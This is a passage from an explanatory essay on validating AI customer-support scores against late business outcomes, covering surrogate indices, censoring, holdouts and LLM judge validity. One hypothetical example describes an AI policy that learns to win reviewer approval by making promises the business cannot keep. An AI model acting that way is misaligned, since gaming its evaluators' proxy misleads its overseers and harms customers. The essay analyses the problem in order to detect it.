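| Reversal of a claim decision on appeal | The insurer's appeals staff or an outside adjudicator | Wrong denials that nobody appeals; overpayments that claimants keep | Make appeals difficult, or settle before a ruling |
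| Error found in a later audit | Auditors who decide a sample of claims again | Facts missing from the file; rare errors in a small sample | Choose easy files, or show auditors the original verdict |
| Renewal | The billing system | Unhappy customers with no good alternative | Renew automatically or offer large discounts |
| Cancellation | The billing system | Customers who stop using the service but keep paying | Make cancelling difficult |
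| Refund for a mistake | The finance team | Mistakes that customers don't notice | Refuse refunds, or label them as goodwill payments |
| Complaint | Complaints staff or a regulator | People who leave quietly or don't know about the error | Log complaints as "feedback" |
| Correction | Staff who amend the record | Errors that nobody looks for | Fix errors without logging them |

Each of these measures also needs a clear denominator. If an insurer denies 1,000 claims, receives 100 appeals and reverses 40 decisions, it can report a reversal rate of 4% of denials or 40% of appeals. Neither rate shows how many of the 900 denials that weren't appealed were wrong, so appeals data needs special treatment.

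A random audit can cover both denied and paid claims, including those that nobody disputes. But an auditor's verdict is also a person's judgment. An audit is most useful for checking reviewers when the auditor can't see the original verdict and has evidence the reviewer lacked, such as the final repair bill. Without new evidence, the audit may measure little more than whether two people reading the same file agree.

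The number of corrections can mislead in either direction. If an accounts team amends 50 invoices in March and 100 in April, the AI may have made twice as many errors, or the team may have checked twice as many invoices. To tell the difference, the team has to record how many invoices it checked, including those that were correct. Renewals are harder to interpret because they arrive late and depend on many things besides support. A customer who got excellent help may still leave because prices rose.

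### Who gets the credit?

Assigning credit for an outcome becomes a commercial dispute when payment depends on it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026) relays a report that Salesforce negotiates some contracts based on how much its AI increases revenue or cuts costs. It also quotes the payments company Stripe, which warns that a sale "could stem from product tweaks, marketing campaigns or seasonality" instead of the software. Stripe adds that customers may argue over whether the vendor earned the credit unless the contract sets out how to assign it. BCG notes that charging per interaction avoids making vendors responsible for outcomes beyond their direct control. The buyer then takes on more of the risk that the interactions achieve nothing.

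People and AI systems also share individual cases. Suppose the AI confirms a guest's identity and finds her booking, then a person issues the refund. Zendesk calls this an "assisted escalation" and doesn't charge. Intercom charges if the company set up the procedure to end in that handoff. Salesforce doesn't charge when the guest escalates, unless her final feedback is positive.

HubSpot can count a conversation as resolved by the AI even if a member of staff steps in without being asked, because only a handoff that the customer initiates prevents a resolution. Its performance page also lists the same conversation among human handoffs. An earlier version of that page defined a resolution as having no human involvement.

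Intercom has a similar rule, which one of its users, bosbeest (2025), disputed in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* after checking 40 tickets from four weeks. Intercom had marked 16 as resolved by Fin, but bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved 9 of them, which would reduce its resolution rate from 40% to 17.5% (the post says 12.5%). bosbeest asked Intercom to stop assuming that Fin resolved an issue when a member of staff replied after Fin. Intercom confirmed that it still charges in such cases if the customer received an answer and didn't ask for more help.

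One dissatisfied user reviewed only 16 tickets, and no second person checked the verdicts. Even if those tickets were typical of that company's, the true share of false resolutions could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The review still shows how a billing rule can damage outcome data. When staff take over a conversation the AI has failed to resolve and the platform records a success for the AI, the failure is missing from the data that the company would use to check its reviewers.

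A company can prevent this by separately recording whether the customer's problem was solved and who did each part of the work. It can then report which cases the AI solved alone, which staff finished and which nobody solved, whatever the vendor's invoice calls them. These categories don't show what the AI caused, because some guests would have received their refunds without contacting support.

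## How can an outcome that arrives late be measured in time?

Renewals, appeals and reopened tickets can arrive weeks or months after the conversation that led to them, but a company usually wants to choose between policies sooner. If it counts only the failures it has seen so far, the newer policy tends to look better because its failures have had less time to appear.

Suppose 10% of the rental company's closed tickets eventually reopen, 60% of them within 7 days and 90% within 30. Of the tickets that the old policy closed 30 days ago, 9% have reopened. Of those that the new policy closed 7 days ago, 6% have reopened. The new policy seems to have cut reopenings by a third, although the two policies are equally good.

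A ticket that hasn't reopened after a week can't yet be counted as a success. Of every 100 tickets closed a week ago, 94 are still closed, and 4 of those will reopen later. Statisticians call the 94 tickets "censored" because the company stopped observing them before learning their final outcome.

### Equal windows and survival curves

The simplest remedy is to watch every ticket for the same length of time. The company counts reopenings within 7 days of closing under both policies and leaves out tickets closed less than 7 days ago. Both policies then have a reopening rate of 6%. The company has to leave out even the recent tickets that have already reopened, because keeping them while dropping those still closed would overstate the rate.

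Measuring both policies over the same window can still favour one that postpones failures. If the new policy tells guests to wait ten days before asking about a refund, fewer of them will return in the first week, even if just as many return eventually. The company should compare the policies at 30 days at least once before relying on the 7-day rate.

A survival curve makes use of tickets of every age. It shows the share still closed at each number of days after closing. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, divides the number of tickets that reopen on each day (d) by the number that were still closed and under observation when the day began (n). It then multiplies together the shares that stayed closed:

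S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t).

Suppose 1,000 tickets were closed 30 days ago and another 1,000 were closed 7 days ago, all under one policy. In their first 7 days, 120 of the 2,000 reopened, so 94% stayed closed. Only the older tickets have been observed beyond day 7. Of the 940 older tickets still closed then, 30 reopened by day 30. The estimated share still closed at day 30 is therefore 0.94 × (1 − 30/940) = 0.91, a reopening rate of 9%. The recent tickets make the first-week estimate more precise, but they don't count as successes after that.

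This calculation assumes that recent tickets will behave like older ones. That is doubtful if a different policy handled the recent tickets, so the company should draw a separate curve for each policy and compare the curves only over the days that both cover. For example, a policy introduced a week ago can be compared with an older one only through day 7.

### Training on unfinished cases

Censoring also corrupts training data, because some of last week's tickets would be labelled as successes even though they will fail later. Online advertisers have the same problem with purchases, which can come up to a month after an advertisement. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) combines a model of whether a user will ever buy with a model of how long buyers take.

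Let p be the chance that an outcome ever happens, and F(t) the share of eventual outcomes that arrive within t days. The chance that a case with no outcome after t days will still have one is

p(1 − F(t)) / (1 − pF(t)).

For the rental company's tickets, this is 4.3% after 7 days and 1.1% after 30, so the model can treat a long silence as a real negative and a short one as too early to judge.

Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential curve, under which an eventual buyer who hasn't yet bought is equally likely to buy on any given day. The ticket example doesn't fit that assumption, because an exponential curve that puts 60% of reopenings in the first 7 days puts 98% of them within 30 days, but the true figure is 90%. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, report that real delays differ between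 advertisers, have long tails, change over time and often fit no standard family of curves.

Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, instead give training examples different weights. Suppose that 6 of 100 tickets closed a week ago have been reopened, and that 10 eventually will be. Their approach would count each of the 6 reopened tickets as 10/6, or about 1.67, and each of the 94 still closed as 90/94, or about 0.96, so the weighted totals match the eventual 10 failures and 90 successes. Yasui and Fujita report that their method beat an existing one on past data and in live tests.

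The weights depend on delays seen in older cases, so they will be wrong if a new policy changes how long customers wait before returning. Waiting for complete labels avoids that problem but makes the training data older. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes this trade-off in advertising. A support company that waits 30 days may train its next policy on conversations from a policy it has already replaced.

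### Predicting the late outcome from early measures

These methods need some of the outcomes to have arrived. The rental company can't use them two weeks into a test to find out whether guests will book another stay within a year. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) propose predicting the late outcome from early measures and comparing the predictions between the two groups in the test.

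The method uses two sets of data. Past data contains guests' early measures (S) and late outcomes (Y), and need not record which policy served them. The new test records the policy (W, which is 0 for the old policy and 1 for the new one) and the early measures, but the late outcomes haven't happened yet. Both can include facts known beforehand (X), such as earlier bookings. The company then takes three steps:

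1. It uses the past data to estimate the average late outcome for guests with given early measures and characteristics, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, past]. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. It calculates the index for every guest in the new test.
3. It subtracts the old-policy group's average index from the new-policy group's.

Suppose the only early measure is repeat contact within 7 days. In the past, 25% of guests who wrote again booked another stay within a year, compared with 40% of those who didn't. In the new test, 30% of guests write again under the old policy and 20% under the new one. The predicted rebooking rates are

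old policy: 0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 25% = 35.5%

new policy: 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 25% = 37.0%.

The company would estimate that the new policy raises rebooking by 1.5 percentage points, a year before it could count the bookings.

The reason this can work takes three lines of algebra. For guests in the test who get the new policy,

E[Y | W = 1] = E[ E[Y | S, X, W = 1] | W = 1 ]

= E[ E[Y | S, X] | W = 1 ]

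= E[ μ(S, X) | W = 1 ].

The first line is always true, since an overall average is the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. We get the second line by assuming that the policy makes no further difference to the late outcome once we know a guest's early measures and characteristics, and the third by assuming that the past relation between early measures and late outcomes still holds. The same steps apply to the old policy, and random assignment lets us read the difference between the two averages as the policy's effect.

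Athey and colleagues name the assumptions as follows. A ⊥ B | C means that knowing A doesn't help predict B once we know C. Y(0) and Y(1) are the outcomes a guest would have under the old and new policies, and S(0) and S(1) are the corresponding early measures. P indicates whether a guest is in the past data or the test.

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Among similar guests, assignment to a policy is unrelated to how they would fare under either one | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) given X, in the test |
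| Surrogacy | The policy affects the late outcome only through the early measures, and nothing hidden drives both | W ⊥ Y given S and X, in the test |
| Comparability | Guests with the same early measures and characteristics have the same late outcomes, on average, in the past data and in the test | P ⊥ Y given S and X |

The past data must also include guests like those in the test, or the company would be guessing beyond its experience.

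### A support case where each assumption fails

Unconfoundedness fails if staff send the easy refunds to the new policy, because fewer of those guests will write again whichever policy is better. A properly randomised test prevents this.

Surrogacy fails if the new policy wrongly tells some guests that no refund is due. They accept the answer and don't write again, but months later they discover the mistake and book elsewhere. Suppose that 37% of the new-policy guests who didn't write again rebook, instead of 40%. The true rebooking rate under the new policy is then 0.80 × 37% + 0.20 × 25% = 34.6%. The company predicted a gain of 1.5 points but suffers a loss of 0.9 points. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox.

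Comparability fails if the company learned the relation between repeat contact and rebooking when guests had to write by email, and has since added a chat button. Guests now use the button for small follow-up questions, so writing again no longer signals much frustration. If 38% of guests who write again book another stay under either policy, compared with 40% of those who don't, the 10-point fall in repeat contact raises rebooking by only 0.2 points.

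A hidden cause can also bias the prediction. Frequent travellers may write to support again less often and book more often, however support treats them. Part of the past gap between 40% and 25% would then reflect who the guests are, and the company would overestimate the gain from preventing repeat contacts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this violates surrogacy even when the policy acts only through the early measures. Recording guests' earlier bookings would help, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the method to causes that nobody recorded.

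Using several early measures usually makes surrogacy more believable. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on an advertisement may predict purchases when the advertisement is informative but not when it is clickbait. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error. The rental company could similarly track whether the refund arrived and whether the guest searched for another stay.

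The company cannot check surrogacy and comparability with these two sources, however much data they contain, because no guest has both a recorded policy and a recorded late outcome. It needs an older test whose late outcomes have arrived.

### How well the index has predicted

Athey and colleagues tested this approach on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, it raised average employment over the next nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They set aside Riverside's late outcomes, learned the relation between early and late outcomes from 13,725 people at three other sites, and predicted Riverside's nine-year effect from outcomes in its first six quarters.

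The index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. The simple difference in employment over those six quarters was 11.7 points, which far overstated the long-term effect because the early gains faded. But with only three quarters of data, the index would have given 4.2 points, and someone making the prediction at the time wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have already matched long-term results in several similar programmes.

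In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger check at Netflix, using 1,098 variants of personalisation algorithms that Netflix had each compared with an existing version. The late outcome was a daily measure for each member, averaged over 63 days. The index predicted it from the first 14 days of the same measure, using a linear formula fitted to data from either the same members before the test or members in a similar test.

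If Netflix had launched every variant with a statistically significant improvement in the index, 79% of the launched variants would also have shown a significant improvement at 63 days (the precision). The launches would have included 65% of all variants that improved significantly at 63 days (the recall), and none that were significantly harmful at that point.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the two methods agreed about 95% of the time. Together with the precision and recall, that figure implies that only about one variant in ten deserved a launch, so even a rule that launched nothing would have agreed with the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also apply the 95% to statistical conclusions generally, which conflicts with their other figures. They report that 79% of the 63-day results and about 86.5% of the index results were not significant, so the two must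 have differed on at least 7.5% of variants.

Shorter tests may still be worthwhile for Netflix even if they miss a third of the good variants. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more two-week tests would make up for the missed launches, and that shorter tests could make room for up to four times as many. The calculation assumes that extra tests cost little and that their gains can be added together.

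The result is good evidence for short tests of personalisation, but it transfers poorly to guests' next bookings. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the index already included part of what it was predicting. Netflix also had 14 daily readings for each member, whereas a guest may book once a year.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The experts said the early version of an outcome is hard to beat as a predictor of the late one, but they named travel bookings as an exception because they are so infrequent. They also warned that a surrogate index often gives much narrower confidence intervals than the late outcome would. Those intervals leave out any error from wrong assumptions, so the prediction can be wrong even when the interval is narrow.

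Evidence from DoorDash, the food-delivery company, is less favourable. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, examined 196 experiments with results at 20 and 55 days. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relation were linear, the same formula would convert early values into late ones for both average customer behaviour and treatment effects. The data were clearly inconsistent with a single formula (p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵). The team had only daily averages from each experiment, so it couldn't run the full index on individual customers.

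Hartog and colleagues instead propose finding past tests whose effects developed like the new test's over the first 20 days, then using those tests' 55-day effects to predict the new one's. This avoids assuming that treatment effects follow the same path as ordinary customer behaviour, but it requires many completed long tests. Their theory also assumes that each test is large enough for chance differences between its groups to be negligible. Sigerson and colleagues warn that in smaller tests, a group that starts with unusually active customers can look better both early and late, so early and late effects can be related even when the treatment did nothing.

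### Tests on language-model products

Sigerson and colleagues mostly discuss changes to ranking algorithms, but note that changing a chatbot's model or prompt may raise a similar problem. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) at Meta tried to predict the seven-day results of randomised tests on an AI assistant before showing the new versions to users.

A classifier was trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours. The training data included only conversations for which the full six hours had passed, so no user who might still return was counted as lost. Each new version then answered the same 4,832 cases, and the classifier scored the answers. A formula fitted to earlier experiments converted the differences in scores into predicted seven-day effects.

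The team checked the predictions on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81.1%, and no predicted clear gain turned out to be a clear loss, or the reverse. Using the classifier's scores without the formula gave an F1 score of 34.3% and 31 predictions in the wrong direction. The team made the predictions before the experiments but decided how to analyse them afterwards. Agreement was weaker when the new and existing versions had similar capabilities, which is often the case with successive versions of a support policy.

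This is encouraging evidence for ranking versions before a live test, but seven days isn't a very long delay, and the outcome was engagement. Meta wants users to come back, but a customer who returns to a support service within six hours may well be doing so because the answer failed. A support company therefore couldn't interpret the same early measure in the same way.

Some companies may want to save more time by simulating customers with language models. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains that predicting long-term effects this way takes two surrogate steps. The simulated customers have to stand in for real customers' early behaviour, and that behaviour has to predict the late outcome. An error in either step can make the prediction wrong. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) applies the index idea to LLM judges' scores, with a new check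 for each policy.

### Long-running holdouts

A company can avoid predicting the late outcome by keeping a random group of customers, called a long-running holdout, on the old policy until the outcome arrives. The rental company could leave 5,000 of its 100,000 guests on the old policy for a year, then compare the share of each group that booked again. The comparison would include every effect of the new policy on bookings, even those nobody had thought to measure, so the company would not have to assume surrogacy or comparability.

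The company has to assign guests, rather than tickets, to a policy and keep each guest on the same one. If a guest has dealt with both policies, her next booking is poor evidence about either.

The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought that early and late effects usually go in the same direction, but said that systematic public evidence is scarce. Reversals were more common when a platform changed the quality of its content. When Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher by most measures after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the holdout group after three months. A new support policy also changes the quality of what customers receive, so the rental company shouldn't rely too heavily on early and late effects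 agreeing.

Small holdouts give imprecise estimates. If about 35% of guests rebook, the 5,000-guest holdout would measure the difference in rebooking with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Splitting the 100,000 guests evenly would reduce the margin to about 0.6 points but keep 50,000 people on what may be the worse policy. Even with the small holdout, the company would lose about 75 returning guests if the new policy raised rebooking by 1.5 points. Staff would also have to keep the old system running and update its cancellation rules, or it would look worse just because they were out of date.

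Frequent retraining, like Airbnb's, makes the result harder to use. If the rental company retrains every four weeks, it will have released about 13 versions by the time the first year's bookings are in. Comparing the holdout with everyone else would show whether the whole series of versions improved on the old policy, but not how the first version would have performed over a year or which later change helped. Sigerson and colleagues describe each customer's outcome in such experiments as a function of the entire sequence of treatments, Y(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_t).

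A surrogate index doesn't remove this difficulty, because a policy that stays in place keeps affecting customers after the company has taken its early measures. A guest whose first conversation goes well in January may contact support again in June. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023) shows that the index captures the lasting effects only of treatment given up to the time of the early measures, so it would leave out the June conversation. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) instead chains predictions from one period to the next, but this requires further assumptions about how each period leads to the next. If the company keeps retraining the policy, it also has to guess what the policy will be like in June.

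As a practical compromise, the company can freeze a few important versions, keep a small random group of guests on each for the full year, and use an index to choose among the releases in between. When the bookings arrive, it can compare them with the index's predictions. Sigerson and colleagues think even a few long experiments are worth running for this comparison.

The company should decide in advance which versions to follow, because teams tend to stop tests early when the results are very good or very bad. If it stops every test that looks harmful in the first two weeks, it will never learn how accurately the index predicts the later effects of such versions.

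## Does a correlation between scores and outcomes show that the scores are valid?

Once outcomes are known, a company can check whether higher-scoring replies were followed by better outcomes. A positive correlation is encouraging, but it can appear even when the scores don't help anyone choose a better reply. The scores may reflect how easy the customer was to satisfy, or the judge may have seen how the conversation ended.

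Chen and colleagues ran this check at the Chinese matchmaking platform. They believe they are the first to test whether dialogue scores with several dimensions predict business results.

### Seven scores for 60 sales conversations

The platform's customers were parents seeking a partner for an adult child. Prices ranged from ¥469 for a month to ¥1,688 for a year. From March to July 2025, the platform recorded 59,316 conversations with human consultants, of which 319 (0.5%) led to a verified payment. A simple random sample of 60 would probably have contained no sales, so the team drew 25 conversations that ended in payment and 35 that didn't.

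The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. The team combined the seven scores into a composite, using weights it had chosen beforehand.

| Dimension | Weight in the composite | Correlation with payment (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Need elicitation (finding out what the customer wants) | 20% | 0.368 |
| Pacing (knowing when to advance the sale and when to wait) | 20% | 0.354 |
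| Empathy | 20% | 0.178 |
| Product accuracy | 10% | 0.156 |
| Objection handling | 15% | 0.143 |
| Brand consistency | 5% | 0.138 |
| Memory of the conversation | 10% | 0.018 |
| Composite | | 0.272 |

Testing seven dimensions makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance, so the team multiplied each p-value by seven. Only need elicitation and pacing were still significant.

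The composite predicted payment less well than either of those two dimensions did alone. Chen and colleagues call this dilution. Suppose two dimensions vary equally, correlate with the outcome at r_A and r_B, and correlate with each other at r_AB. Their average correlates with the outcome at

(r_A + r_B) / √(2(1 + r_AB)).

A composite score can correlate with an outcome more strongly than its parts do when each part adds new information about that outcome. If two dimensions each have a correlation of 0.37 with payment and are unrelated to each other, their average has a correlation of 0.52. If the second dimension is instead unrelated to both the first and payment, the average has a correlation of only 0.26, because the second dimension adds variation that has nothing to do with payment.

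The team tried six sets of weights. The best set weighted pacing at 40% and memory at zero, and its composite had a correlation of 0.351 with outcomes. Truly equal weights gave 0.230. The paper compares 0.351 with the original composite's 0.272, but the two figures were calculated with different methods for handling missing scores. With the method used for 0.351, the original composite's correlation is 0.291, so reweighting added about 0.06. The new composite still correlated no more strongly with outcomes than need elicitation alone.

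Dropping memory from a reward on this evidence would be risky. If nearly all the consultants remembered what customers had told them, memory scores would have varied too little to predict outcomes, but an AI agent that forgot the child's age could still lose the sale. Chen and colleagues attribute the result for memory to the rubric rather than the judge's accuracy, but no human had scored the same conversations, so the judge may have measured memory badly.

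### A pilot that pointed the other way

In an earlier pilot of 14 conversations, better scores seemed to go with worse results. The three that ended in a deal had an average composite score of 2.48, compared with 2.70 for the other 11.

The pilot mixed ten conversations by an AI agent with four by human consultants, and all three deals came from the consultants' conversations. The team had taken the human conversations from completed transactions but chose the AI ones for high customer engagement. The AI agent scored better than the consultants on memory and worse on pacing. A high memory score was therefore partly a sign that a conversation was the AI agent's, which made good memory appear to hurt sales.

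Among the 60 human conversations, buyers had a higher average composite (2.82) than the rest (2.46), as expected. Chen and colleagues conclude that mixing the two kinds of agent largely caused the reversal in the pilot. Chance may also have contributed, because the pilot's only human conversation without a deal had the second-highest composite of the 14. The pilot's results were also inconsistent with each other, since the composite was positively correlated (0.355, not significant) with a language model's estimate of the level of trust each customer had reached.

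A company that pools human and AI conversations could make the same mistake. It should calculate the correlation separately for each kind of agent before combining them.

### How much the 60 conversations can support

The sample is too small to rank the dimensions with confidence. The 95% interval for memory runs from about −0.24 to 0.28 and overlaps the one for need elicitation. The team didn't test whether the composite really predicts payment less well than its best parts, so dilution is plausible but not established.

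The team also chose the two groups by different rules. The conversations that ended in a sale came from a set of 170 "golden" conversations and needed at least five customer messages. The other conversations needed at least eight and came from a range of consultants. If the golden set favoured skilled consultants or model conversations, the sales conversations would have scored higher partly because of how the team collected them.

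The team did some testing of the new weights on fresh data, designing them on the pilot before trying them on the 60 conversations. It also split the 60 into four periods, fitted weights to three and tested them on the fourth, rotating through all four. Scores using the fitted weights had an average correlation with outcomes of 0.294, compared with 0.179 for equal weights, and did better in three of the four periods. With only 15 conversations in each test, the results varied widely, so they only weakly support the new weights.

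Because 42% of the sample ended in payment, the platform also can't use the correlation to predict results in daily use. Suppose 15 of the 25 buyers and 7 of the 35 non-buyers reach a pass mark on the score. In the sample, 68% of the conversations that pass end in payment, and the correlation is 0.41. If the same pass rates held across all 59,316 conversations, only 1.6% of those that pass would end in payment, and the correlation would be 0.07. The score separates buyers from non-buyers equally well in both cases. A correlation depends on how common the outcome is, so companies shouldn't compare correlations from samples with very different success rates.

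Payment is also an imperfect outcome. Chen and colleagues report that trust broke down after the purchase in half of the golden conversations, and that many mentioned refunds. A score that predicts payment might favour consultants who sell to people who later regret it.

### When the judge has seen the ending

The judge read each conversation in full, including the customer's replies. If a customer asks how to pay, the judge may take that as evidence that the consultant paced the sale well. The score then contains information about the outcome it is supposed to predict.

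Leakage can happen even if the transcript never mentions a payment. Chen and colleagues point out that customers who already intend to buy answer questions readily and raise few objections, which makes the consultant look good at pacing and at eliciting needs. The team found that each extra point for pacing went with 2.71 times the odds of payment, and with 3.18 times the odds among conversations of the same length. Conversation length doesn't explain the link, but the customer's willingness to buy still could.

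The team suggests scoring only the early part of each conversation and testing whether those scores predict what happens later. The rental company could similarly score each refund chat twice, once in full and once cut off right after the reply under review. If the correlation with repeat contact fell from 0.40 to 0.10, most of the scores' predictive power would have come from how the guest reacted.

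A score that includes the guest's reaction can still be useful as an early measure of the outcome. But the company can't use it to choose between drafts, because the guest hasn't reacted to either of them yet.

### Easy tickets and hard tickets

Cutting off the transcript leaves the guest's original question in view, and some questions are much easier to resolve than others. Suppose the rental company sends every draft, whether or not the reviewer approves it, and later records which tickets were solved. (If it sent only approved drafts, it would have no outcomes for the rejected ones.)

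| | Approved | Solved if approved | Solved if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy tickets | 450 | 90% | 90% |
| 500 hard tickets | 150 | 40% | 40% |
| All 1,000 tickets | 600 | 77.5% | 46.25% |

The approved drafts solve 405 easy tickets and 60 hard ones, or 465 out of 600. The rejected drafts solve 45 easy tickets and 140 hard ones, or 185 out of 400. Approval looks like a good predictor, with a gap of 31 percentage points and a correlation of 0.32, close to the figures for need elicitation and pacing.

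Reviewers approve more drafts when the ticket is easy, and easy tickets get solved more often, so approval and resolution are correlated across all tickets. But among easy tickets alone, or hard ones alone, approval doesn't predict whether a ticket will be solved. Training a policy to win more approvals wouldn't solve more tickets. The company could also raise its approval rate just by sending the AI more easy tickets.

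Comparing approved and rejected drafts within each group removes the false signal in this example because the tickets have only two levels of difficulty. Real tickets vary in difficulty within any category. A refund by card is usually simpler than one that involves a closed bank account, so some of the confounding will remain if the company labels both "refund".

The company can check for this problem by using a scorer that sees only the guest's message. If that scorer predicts the outcome about as well as the reviewer's score does, the reviewer's score may measure little more than difficulty. In the example, the correlation between a ticket being easy and being solved is 0.52, higher than the 0.32 between approval and being solved.

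Researchers use scorers of this kind to test methods for evaluating machine translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes "sentinel" metrics, one of which rates translations from the source text alone. It gives every translation of the same passage the same score, so it can't identify the best one, and a good method for comparing translation metrics should rank it low. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) found that this sentinel was the best of the existing trained models at predicting which texts are hard to translate. A score can therefore predict how hard a task is without helping to choose between answers to it.

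### Choosing the best reply to one message

In rejection sampling, the company must pick the best of several replies to the same guest. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how well an LLM judge makes that choice. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, with four AI replies to each. GPT-5 scored the replies from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data.

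Across all the replies, the correlation was 0.47. To see what the scores were worth in practice, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible gain they captured:

(average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best replies − average quality of random picks).

The judge's picks achieved 21.0% of the possible improvement in average quality over random choice. For example, if random picks had an average quality of 0.70 and the best replies 0.90, the judge's picks would average about 0.74. The judge picked the best of the four replies for 31.6% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

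The correlation is much higher than the gain because most of the variation was between prompts. Some prompts got good replies from every model and others got poor ones. We can split each score into the average for its prompt and the reply's distance from that average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. The overall correlation combines the two parts:

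r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19).

For r to be 0.47, r_between has to be about 0.53. The first term then contributes 0.41 and the second only 0.06. All four replies to a prompt share the same prompt average, so the 0.41 doesn't help in choosing among them.

Ties made the choice harder still. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and for 67% of the pairs of replies to the same prompt, it gave both replies the same score. When Landesberg instead showed GPT-5 two replies and asked which was better, the share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, but some of those pairs included a deliberately bad reply, which made the task easier. In smaller tests that compared every pair among four replies, direct comparison did worse than scoring each reply separately. A company would have to try both methods on its own tickets.

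Deliberately bad replies can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added one bad reply per prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the four original replies. A support team that tests its judge on a mixture of good drafts and nonsense will get a similarly inflated correlation.

Five other judges captured between 18.6% and 69.4% of the possible gain on a sample of 500 prompts, so the 21% figure doesn't apply to judges generally. All five still had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. Landesberg notes that the reference scores are themselves proxies for quality, so the study doesn't show how often a judge picks the reply that solves a customer's problem.

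A high overall correlation can still help the company compare the average quality of two policies over many tickets, if both handle the same mix of tickets. To choose between drafts, the company needs evidence about replies to the same message.

That evidence is hard to collect from business outcomes, because the company can send only one reply to each guest. But it can ask a reviewer to choose between two acceptable drafts, then pick at random which one to send. Suppose it does this for 2,000 tickets and solves 70% when it sends the reviewer's favourite and 65% when it sends the other draft. The 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 9 percentage points. Because the company picked the drafts at random, ticket difficulty can't explain the gap. A reviewer whose approvals carried no information, as in the table of easy and hard tickets, would produce a gap close to zero.

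### The surrogate paradox

A score that predicts outcomes well under the current policy can still mislead a company that uses it to choose a new one. This is the surrogate paradox, in which the proxy improves but the outcome gets worse. For example, wrongly telling some guests that no refund was due reduced repeat contacts, but it also reduced rebookings.

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs improved a proxy for the risk of sudden death but more than doubled the death rate. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide could suppress them. The trial enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs did suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports that 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died within an average of 10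 months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

The same thing can happen with approvals:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies approved | 50% | 70% |
| Solved if approved | 80% | 65% |
| Solved if rejected | 50% | 45% |
| Solved overall | 65% | 59% |

Approved replies do better than rejected ones under both policies, and the new policy gets more approvals. Yet it solves fewer tickets, perhaps because it has learned to make promises that reviewers like but the payment team can't keep.

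*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Let S⁰ and Y⁰ be the scores and outcomes under the old policy, and S¹ and Y¹ the scores and outcomes under the new one, with higher values being better.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under either policy (a = 0 or 1), replies with higher scores have better outcomes | P(Yᵃ > y given Sᵃ = s) rises with s |
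| 2 | The new policy gets higher scores throughout the range | P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s |
| 3 | Replies with the same score turn out at least as well under the new policy | P(Y¹ > y given S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y given S⁰ = s) for every s |

We can see why they are enough by averaging over the scores:

P(Y¹ > y) = Σ P(Y¹ > y given S¹ = s) × P(S¹ = s)

≥ Σ P(Y⁰ > y given S⁰ = s) × P(S¹ = s)

≥ Σ P(Y⁰ > y given S⁰ = s) × P(S⁰ = s) = P(Y⁰ > y).

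The second line uses condition 3. The third line uses the other two conditions. If higher scores go with better outcomes, replacing the new policy's scores with the old policy's lower ones can't improve the average outcome. In the approval example, condition 3 fails because approved replies solve 80% of tickets under the old policy and 65% under the new one.

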